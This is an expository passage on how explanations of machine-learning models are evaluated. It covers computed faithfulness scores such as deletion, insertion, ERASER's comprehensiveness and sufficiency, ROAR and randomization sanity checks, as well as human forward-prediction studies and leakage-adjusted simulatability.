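Computed scores, the functionally grounded level of the 2017 taxonomy, are the least expensive substitute for human tests. Researchers design most of them to measure faithfulness and apply them mostly to feature attributions such as heat maps. They cannot compare a heat map with the right answer because, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew which inputs were important to the model would not need a method to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see how the model's output changes, or they scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes.

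### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores for heat maps that explain image classifiers. They offered these scores as an alternative to comparing a heat map with a box that a person drew around the object. That comparison penalises an accurate map when the network relies on the background.

Their deletion score takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the probability it gives to its predicted class.
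2. Replace the pixels that the heat map ranks highest with a constant value, such as black, and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area means that the probability fell early, so the heat map had put the pixels that affected the output near the top.

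Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a wolf. The photograph has four equal patches: snow, face, body and sky. Heat map A ranks the snow first, and heat map B ranks the face first.

| Patches removed | Removed under map A | Probability of "wolf" | Removed under map B | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.90 | None | 0.90 |
| 1 | Snow | 0.30 | Face | 0.80 |
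| 2 | Snow, face | 0.20 | Face, body | 0.70 |
| 3 | Snow, face, body | 0.10 | Face, body, snow | 0.10 |
| 4 | All | 0.10 | All | 0.10 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the four average heights. For map A that is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.275. For map B it is 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.10) = 0.525. Map A gets the better score because this network relies on snow. The calculation doesn't use the animal's true species, so map A would still score 0.275 if the photograph showed a husky and the network's output were wrong.

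The insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in ranked order, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used both scores to support their own method, also called RISE. RISE runs the network on thousands of copies of an image with random regions darkened, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion for one widely used network. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694.

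### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to text with a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. The passages a model or person picks out as support are called rationales. Comprehensiveness is the probability the model gives its predicted class on the full text, minus the probability it gives that class once the rationale is removed. A large difference means that the rationale influenced the output. Sufficiency is the drop in probability from the full text when the model is run on the rationale alone. A small drop means that the rationale contains enough for the model to reach its output.

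A text with repeated evidence shows why both comprehensiveness and sufficiency are needed. Suppose a model gives a film review that praises "superb acting and a wonderful script" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the explanation highlights only "superb". Removing that word lowers the probability only to 0.93 because "wonderful" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0.02. "Superb" alone gets 0.92, so the explanation is nearly sufficient. If the explanation highlighted both words and removing them lowered the probability to 0.50, comprehensiveness would be 0.45.

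### Removing inputs and retraining

All of these scores come from running the model on inputs it would not normally receive. A photograph with black holes in it looks unlike anything in the network's training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels were important. Petsiuk and colleagues recognized this problem, noting that if an oval region happens to be the first to appear on a plain background, the network may classify the image as a balloon.

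Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to classify most images correctly.

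Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, they replace the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest with the average colour. They then train a new network on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. They do this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. The better the explanation method, the further accuracy falls. They also include rankings that ignore the network, one random and one from a standard edge detector.

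Hooker and colleagues tested what retraining adds using synthetic data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, so the uninformative ones were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as these features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features, leaving only the informative ones.

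On the real images, three popular methods did no better than random ranking on any of the three datasets, and generally did worse. They were the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the results for 15 noisy copies of an image, did not beat random ranking either. Its close relatives SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 results before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both beat random ranking by a wide margin.

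ROAR takes a lot of computation. Eighteen rankings, five levels of damage, three datasets and five repeats require about 1,350 training runs. Another weakness is that the retrained network is not the one the heat map explains, so it may use information that the original ignored. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, which is why Hooker and colleagues remove pixels at several levels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a method always removes a bird's outline, the network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole.

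*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR gives better scores to blurry heat maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information, so removing a solid block destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues themselves observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that scored best, seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Some of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of their heat maps.

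### Randomization checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps without removing anything from the image. They reasoned that a heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. In the model-parameter test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new heat map with the original. In the data test, they trained a second network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

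Heat maps from the plain gradient changed under both tests, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. A map that would look nearly the same for a random network can't help someone find the cause of a trained network's mistakes.

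Results for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they scrambled several blocks of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird in the explanation image. The pixel rankings also stayed similar when the researchers ignored whether each pixel pushed the output up or down. When they included the direction, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. A person comparing the images from before and after scrambling could easily have missed the change.

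A method that fails the check on a particular network has a serious problem, but passing shows little, because a map can change whenever the network does and still be wrong about it. Whether a method fails may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, by contrast, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight the bird.

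### When scores and explanations disagree

The plain gradient passes the randomization checks but does no better than random ranking under ROAR. Both results can hold because a map can depend on the network without ranking its pixels well, but a researcher who ran only one of the tests would reach a different verdict depending on which one it was.

Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that maps with a few sharp peaks score better on deletion, because the probability drops early, while maps that spread over more of the relevant area score better on insertion. In its experiments, RISE did especially well on insertion, and the paper's new method did best on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, which is a fair reason, but the recommendation also favors its own method.

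Scores also depend on how a test fills the hidden parts of an image. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier criticism that a test gives better scores to any method that fills hidden regions the same way internally. RISE is an example, since it builds its maps by darkening regions to zero and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blurring for the insertion test because it raised every method's score, and rejected it for deletion because a good network can often infer what is in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

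Explanation methods also disagree with one another. For the same model and the same loan applicant, one method may rank income first while another ranks a missed payment first. Krishna and colleagues (2022) called this the disagreement problem and found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed ran into it in their daily work. They suggested that sound evaluation scores could help practitioners decide which explanation to rely on, but that would work only if the scores agreed with one another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control the amount of disagreement while training the model. Agreement between two methods makes a model more convenient to use, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because both methods could make the same mistake.

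### Heat maps and judgements about images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared computed scores with people's accuracy. Their 320 lay participants, recruited online, judged whether an image classifier had labelled each photograph correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw one of four kinds of explanation or none. Each person answered 30 scored questions, about either everyday ImageNet pictures or dog breeds.

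Two of the explanations were heat maps computed from the classifier, one by Grad-CAM and one by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence highest. A third heat map came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The fourth explanation showed the three training images from the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph.

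| What people saw besides the photograph and label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and the map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three heat maps did not differ significantly. On the dog photographs, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images both made people significantly less accurate than confidence alone did. These results come from a deliberately difficult mix of photographs. The classifier misclassified two thirds of them, and half of its errors were on images the researchers had subtly altered to fool it.

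Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered images in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, people reached 84.8% with confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map, compared with 80.8% for a rule that accepted a label whenever the classifier's confidence was high enough. Part of the gain is probably because people with explanations tended to accept more of the classifier's labels, most of which were right. On the dogs, people did worse than the automatic rule whether they saw confidence alone or a heat map.

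For the 150 unaltered images in each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers then compared three computed scores with people's accuracy on each image. All three scores measure whether a heat map overlaps a box that a person drew around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. For the other three combinations of method and dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

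This is good evidence against using overlap with a box as a stand-in for usefulness, but it does not test faithfulness scores, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare people's accuracy with deletion, insertion or ROAR. The correlations also compare images within one method, so they do not show whether a method with a better average score helps people more. Each group had at least 30 people answering 30 questions each about 450 images, so only about two people judged each image with each explanation. Accuracy on an image could therefore take few values besides 0%, 50% and 100%, and this noise pulls even a real correlation towards zero.

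A smaller test involved 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. The test had so few people, and no group that saw only the model's confidence, that it gives no estimate of how much either explanation affected accuracy.

### Deletion scores and predicting the model

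Colin and colleagues tested a faithfulness score against forward prediction rather than decisions. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for three experiments, with about 30 people in each of eight groups per experiment. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted the output for seven new images. Six groups saw heat maps while studying, each from a different method. One group saw no explanation, and one saw a placebo map computed without the model. Nobody saw explanations during the test, so a heat map could not help just by giving away the answer.

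One experiment used a model that relied on the background to tell wolves from huskies, like the one in the LIME paper. After three rounds, people who had studied without explanations correctly predicted 62.9% of the model's outputs, and those who had studied with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1%. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, and SmoothGrad also helped significantly, but the placebo did not help. In the second experiment, people learned how a model separated two families of leaves that differ in fine details such as veins. The gains were smaller, and significant only for SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the plain gradient, which had been among the worst methods for the wolves. The third experiment used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes that a standard network often confused, and no method helped significantly.

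Colin and colleagues plotted each method's gain against its deletion score. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods on the wolf and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. They concluded that developers who focus on faithfulness may be making explanations less useful.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Each experiment compares only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Deletion is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness, for the reasons that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their networks. A weak relation could mean that faithful maps do not help people, or that deletion fails to identify the faithful ones.

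ROAR does not closely match these results either. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both wolves and leaves, but it did no better than random ranking under ROAR. This comparison is uncertain because, according to Hooker and colleagues, the public SmoothGrad code squares the results by default, and the squared version did well in their tests.

For the foxes, Colin and colleagues propose that a heat map shows which parts of the image the model used but not which features of those parts mattered. Knowing that the model used the ears does not help someone who cannot tell whether pointed or rounded ears mean "kit fox". The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in each pair of classes, and the heat maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This fits their explanation, but the result rests on three pairs of classes.

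### Overlap scores and ratings of text explanations

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a public ranking of programs that answer questions from Wikipedia. Each program also selects the sentences that support its answer, and the ranking compares the answer and the sentences with those people marked as correct. The main measure for the sentences is F1, which balances precision (the share of selected sentences that are right) and recall (the share of right sentences that the program selected). In one example, a program answered correctly but selected only one of the two right sentences, plus an irrelevant one, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.5.

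The study used the outputs of ten real programs from the ranking and five artificial ones, such as a program that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Seventy-five Mechanical Turk workers, five per program, each rated a program's output on 25 questions. They rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether it helped them see how the program had reached the answer. The study also recorded how long they took and how usable and tiring they found the program.

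Scores for the answers closely followed people's ratings of correctness, but scores for the explanations did not closely follow any one rating. Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures put programs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite, and most of the values were below 0.5. A statistical grouping of the measures put the ranking's headline score, which combines answer and explanation, in a different group from every human rating. Three other computed scores fell in the same group as the ratings of explanations, including one that measures how much of the answer appears inside the selected sentences. Schuff and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, in which the best correlations with human ratings were 0.29 among ten computed scores and 0.39 among eleven. In the second study, two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

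They also report that the headline score's correlation with people's ratings fell from moderately positive to negative across successive 12-month windows of submissions. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. The pattern is plausible, but the windows contain at most ten real programs in total, so each correlation is based on only a few. The study also compares scores with opinions more than with performance. Completion time was the only behavioural measure, and nobody scored whether the workers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

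### The case for measuring faithfulness separately

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, argue that an explanation's faithfulness, stability and readability are weak evidence of whether it helps in a particular application, and that researchers should measure users' decisions instead. That is sound advice for a bank choosing which explanations to show its fraud analysts. But measuring decisions doesn't make faithfulness scores unnecessary, because an explanation can make users' decisions more accurate without correctly describing the model.

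In the invented insurance example, the explanation added one correct decision in 100 by making people accept more of the AI's outputs, right or wrong. Now suppose that fraudsters change their methods, the AI is right on only 60 claims in 100, and people accept right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. On average, people who see only the output would decide 66.5 claims in 100 correctly, and people who also see the explanation would decide 63.5 correctly. A study that measured only decisions made while the AI was performing well would not have shown that the explanation could reduce the number of correct decisions.

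In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a heat map made without the classifier produced about the same accuracy as Grad-CAM on both sets of images, and significantly higher accuracy than Extremal Perturbation on the dogs. A reader could not have told from the accuracy figures which maps had any connection with the classifier. That connection is essential for some users. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model relies on an applicant's neighbourhood needs an accurate account of the model, even if showing it to loan officers would change none of their decisions.

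People's opinions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, as Herman warned. Schuff and colleagues add that if the system behind an explanation is replaced with one that works differently, the explanation stays just as convincing but is no longer faithful. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues measure the two properties separately, using agreement with human rationales for plausibility, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency for faithfulness.

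This defence depends on the scores measuring faithfulness, and researchers still disagree about whether they do. *ERASER* calls the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. ROAR remains in use, and the 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* gives guidelines for interpreting ROAR results more cautiously. That paper examines whether benchmarks identify the methods that describe a model correctly, not whether those methods help people.

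*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) applies to text the kind of check that Murdoch and colleagues suggested, in which researchers invent the pattern that a model learns. The test gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Nothing else in the text could predict the label, so a model trained on these reviews must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. The test then examined attention weights, which are numbers inside many language models that set how much each word contributes to the next step of the calculation. Some researchers treat these weights as explanations. A faithful explanation should have put nearly all of its weight on the articles, but the articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

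## Asking people to predict the model

Since a faithful explanation may still teach its reader nothing, researchers also test what readers learn, usually by asking them to predict the model's output, a task called forward prediction. The task is cheap because students or online workers can stand in for doctors and fraud analysts. Researchers can get the right answer to every question by running the model, even when nobody knows the truth about the case. Success also looks like understanding, since a person who can predict what a model will do seems to know how it works. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe tests on proxy tasks as the most common type of user study of explanations and name forward prediction as a common example.

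### From simulatability to forward prediction

Simulatability began as a property of models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) used the term for the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The person reads the model itself, without a separate explanation. A model's size can therefore matter more than its type. Lipton argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A whole decision tree may also be too large to take in even though the path that a single case follows through it is short.

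Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the idea into an experiment the following year, and the meaning of "simulatability" shifted. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone who has a model's explanations can predict its outputs. A model can meet these newer definitions without meeting Lipton's. For example, someone who has noticed that a model answers "no" to nearly every question about rain can predict those answers without knowing any of its calculations.

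### Three designs

In the simplest design, which Doshi-Velez and Kim described, participants see the explanation of an output while they predict that output. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* used a version of this design to compare image classifiers that match parts of a photograph to stored examples. Across 607 sets of explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's decision 85% to 96% of the time for four methods and 48.77% for a fifth, in which one stored example can belong to several classes.

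A low score in this design means that people could not work out the model's output even from an explanation of that output. A high score is harder to interpret because the explanation may contain the answer. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability next to its feature weights.

The second design separates studying from testing. Hase and Bansal's version has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 cases, each with its correct label and the model's output, but no explanations.
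2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back.
3. The participant studies the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the output for the same new cases again.

The change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction is the estimated effect of the explanations. Participants never see explanations of the test cases, so they can't copy the answers from them. However, they have to remember what they studied, which some told Hase and Bansal was difficult. By the second round they have also seen the study cases twice and had practice at predicting, and no group did both rounds without explanations. Practice could make the explanations look more helpful than they are, although tiredness could do the opposite. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem in their heat-map experiments by assigning people to study either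 with or without explanations.

In the third design, counterfactual prediction, people use one case to predict how the model will treat a slightly different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking participants what they would change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal thought such open-ended answers would be hard to collect in large numbers, so they edited the inputs themselves. Participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They then predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

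All three designs need a guard against people who ignore the model and just answer the question. Hase and Bansal's movie-review model, which sorted reviews into positive and negative, was right on about 81% of test reviews. A participant who judged every review correctly without thinking about the model would therefore have predicted about 81% of its outputs. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was right on half of them. They also made participants answer every question. If people can skip cases, an explanation method whose rules cover only a few cases gets a misleadingly high score.

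### Explanations that give away the answer

Leakage is hardest to avoid when explanations are ordinary sentences, because a reason for an answer usually mentions or implies the answer. One common-sense question is about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, and the choices are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model explained that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A reader who saw that sentence and the three choices could name the model's answer without reading the question.

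In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time in a collection of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time in a collection of sentence pairs. The task for each pair is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They do not count this leakage as a defect, since good explanations tend to leak. They wanted to know what an explanation contributes beyond restating the answer.

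For each case, an observer predicts the model's output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) then takes three steps:

1. Put the case in the leaking group if the observer got the output right from the explanation alone, and otherwise in the non-leaking group.
2. Within each group, subtract the observer's accuracy with the input alone from the accuracy with the input and the explanation.
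3. Average the two differences, giving each group the same weight whatever its size.

LAS is ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁), where LAS₀ and LAS₁ are the differences for the non-leaking and leaking groups. The following figures are invented.

| Group | Cases | Right from the input alone | Right from input and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
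| All cases | 100 | 68 (68%) | 86 (86%) | +18 points |

Without the correction, the explanations appear to raise accuracy by 18 points. The leakage-adjusted score is ½ × (25 − 10) = 7.5 points. The uncorrected figure is higher because leaking explanations are four times as common here as non-leaking ones. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that the non-leaking explanations mislead the observer.

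Real explanations gave a similar result. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer, because their method needs thousands of predictions. On the common-sense questions, it predicted 92.31% of a model's outputs when given the reasons that the model had generated for its answers, and 90.11% when given explanations written by people. Adjusting for leakage reversed the order, with scores of −1.31 for the generated reasons and 14.73 for the human ones.

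The correction has two weaknesses. A lucky guess from the explanation alone is enough to classify a case as leaking, and a blind guess among three answers is right a third of the time. When 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% of cases determine half of the score.

An artificial observer may also learn different things from an explanation than a person would. To check, three of the researchers played the observer themselves on 600 cases. They agreed fairly well with the language model on which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53), but less on how much each explanation helped (0.29). Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from Mechanical Turk workers. The ratings were not clearly related to the leakage-adjusted score, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

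### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Some explanations fully determine the output, such as a short list of rules that is itself the model. People's accuracy in predicting the output then mostly reflects how carefully they read, but researchers can still measure how long they take. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* to find out which features of a rule list make it hard to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who were both on the team, had guessed in 2017 that the number and form of an explanation's "cognitive chunks" would matter.

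The rules concerned aliens, so that no participant could rely on prior knowledge. In one setting, the rules gave the foods that an alien wants in various moods and kinds of weather, and in the other they gave the drugs that suit its symptoms. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand to resemble those that an algorithm would learn. Participants answered three kinds of question:

- In forward prediction, they picked a food or drug that the rules would recommend for this alien.
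- In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules.
- In the counterfactual question, they said whether the recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 Mechanical Turk workers, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who answered practice questions correctly and spent no more than five minutes on any question. Among correct answers, each newly defined concept added about 6 seconds to response time in both settings. An extra line added about 1 second, and an extra item in a rule's conclusion added about 2. Over the ranges tested, new concepts added around 20 seconds and length around 10. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no reliable effect on time, although designers of rule lists often try to minimise such repetition.

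Participants were also faster, by 13 seconds for drugs and 8 for foods, when the researchers spelled out a concept inside a rule instead of defining it separately and using its name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite and could only guess at the reason. One guess was that the separate definitions might have made the list harder to scan. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward prediction, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong.

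None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, partly because participants knew that accuracy came before speed and the practice questions had removed more than half of the recruits. The experiment supports a claim about reading time among people who can already follow the rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted this kind of validation before anyone relied on a computed score, and the result gives researchers who shorten a rule list some grounds for saying that people will read it faster.

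Lage and colleagues also asked participants how easy each explanation was to use, and the ratings largely followed response times. They warn that online workers who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to prefer explanations that let them finish sooner.

### Learning from examples and from explanations

People cannot work out a complex model's output by reading the model, so they have to form an impression of how it behaves. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) compared two ways to help people form this impression: showing them the model's actual answers and showing them explanations.

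The study's model answered questions about photographs by choosing among 1,000 possible answers. It had habits that an observer could learn, such as often giving the main colour of the whole picture when asked for the colour of a small object. The study used seven questions, among them "Is it raining?" and "What time is it?", with 100 photographs for each. Each of the 280 Mechanical Turk workers saw one question with all 100 of its photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test, which produced 28,000 responses. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

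Feedback greatly improved workers' predictions. Workers who received none correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 62.66% of the time, slightly better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting success. Those who learned the result after each training photograph scored 13.09 points higher on the test. Feedback also raised accuracy in predicting the model's exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%. Always naming the model's most frequent answer to each question would have scored 31.43%, so the workers had learned more than its most frequent answers.

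Explanations made no significant difference to how well people predicted the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried two kinds of heat map and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without naming those answers. They showed explanations with feedback, explanations without feedback, and both together during training only. One worker who had seen explanations said that the model could focus on the right spot and still answer wrongly. The bar chart may have contained little useful information, since a small neural network trained on the same kind of information correctly predicted the model's success or failure only 61.43% of the time. A network that received all 1,000 probabilities reached 81%.

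Hase and Bansal criticise this study, among others, for testing people on the same cases that the explanations described. That flaw can inflate the benefit of explanations, so it doesn't easily explain why this study found none. The study's size is a more serious limit. Its 280 workers were split across two tasks and several combinations of feedback and explanation, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

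### Five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal tested a wider range of methods with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students took part twice, which made 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One model classified movie reviews, and the other used personal records, such as census data, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the study included four methods:

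- Anchor gives a rule under which the model's output very probably stays the same.
- The prototype method uses a model that classifies each case by its resemblance to stored examples, and shows the closest one.
- The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- A composite shows all of these together with LIME.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. Each response counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test. An asterisk marks a change with p < 0.05.

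| Method | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward prediction | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Hase and Bansal found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. Even the two significant results need caution, because the table contains 20 tests, and if no method had any effect, chance would produce one result with p < 0.05 on average. The margins of error are also wide, between 8 and 13 points either way, so the study does not rule out that several of the methods raise accuracy by 5 or 10 points.

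One movie review shows how an explanation can fail even when it is true of the original case. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but rated it negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Anchor explained the original rating by the presence of "bittersweet", which gave participants no information about a review without that word. LIME gave the changed words weights too small to suggest that the rating would flip. After seeing explanations, people predicted the new rating correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

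Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings then predicted more accurately. For the movie reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income records was almost the same. The composite was among the best-rated methods in both tasks but did not clearly improve predictions in either. These ranges don't rule out a real relation, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge, because a gain of 5 points per step would be considerable across the seven-point scale.

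### Foreseeing the model's mistakes

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested heat maps and also showed which outputs people find hard to predict. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, judged whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could consult 12 similar images and the classifier's results on them: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw heat maps on these examples, and half of each group also saw the classifier's numerical scores. Nobody saw a heat map for the photograph they were judging.

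People with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The scores had no significant effect, and neither the heat maps nor the scores changed how confident people felt.

The heat maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. With heat maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a heat map can highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% without. People who saw no heat maps more often mentioned the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that properties such as lighting and contrast can also affect the classifier, but a map of important pixels cannot show them. A heat map could therefore direct attention to the ears and away from the poor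 light that caused a mistake.

Participants' accuracy varied greatly with the classifier's result. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of correct detections but only 46.9% of false alarms and 36.7% of misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, perhaps for the people with heat maps alone, and these figures are also below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, so people who assumed a reasonably good classifier were bound to do badly. Alqaraawi and colleagues say their design does not support firm conclusions about separate types of result.

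### From predicting the model to deciding with it

The experiments with real models suggest that people learn a model's behaviour largely by watching it. After studying 16 cases without explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants predicted about 70% of the outputs in the forward-prediction test, where giving the true label every time would have scored 50%. The explanations available between 2018 and 2020 raised people's accuracy by a few percentage points in some settings and had no measurable effect in others. Even a clear gain would be ambiguous evidence of understanding, because a person can learn that a model tends to output "daytime" without learning why.

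Researchers who use these tests to choose explanations for a hospital or a bank assume that people who predict a model better will also make better decisions with it. None of the four studies tested this assumption. Chandrasekaran and colleagues make the best case for it. Suppose someone asks a model to name the species of a bird they cannot identify. If they know from experience that the model fails when a bird is partly hidden, they can tell when to distrust its answer.

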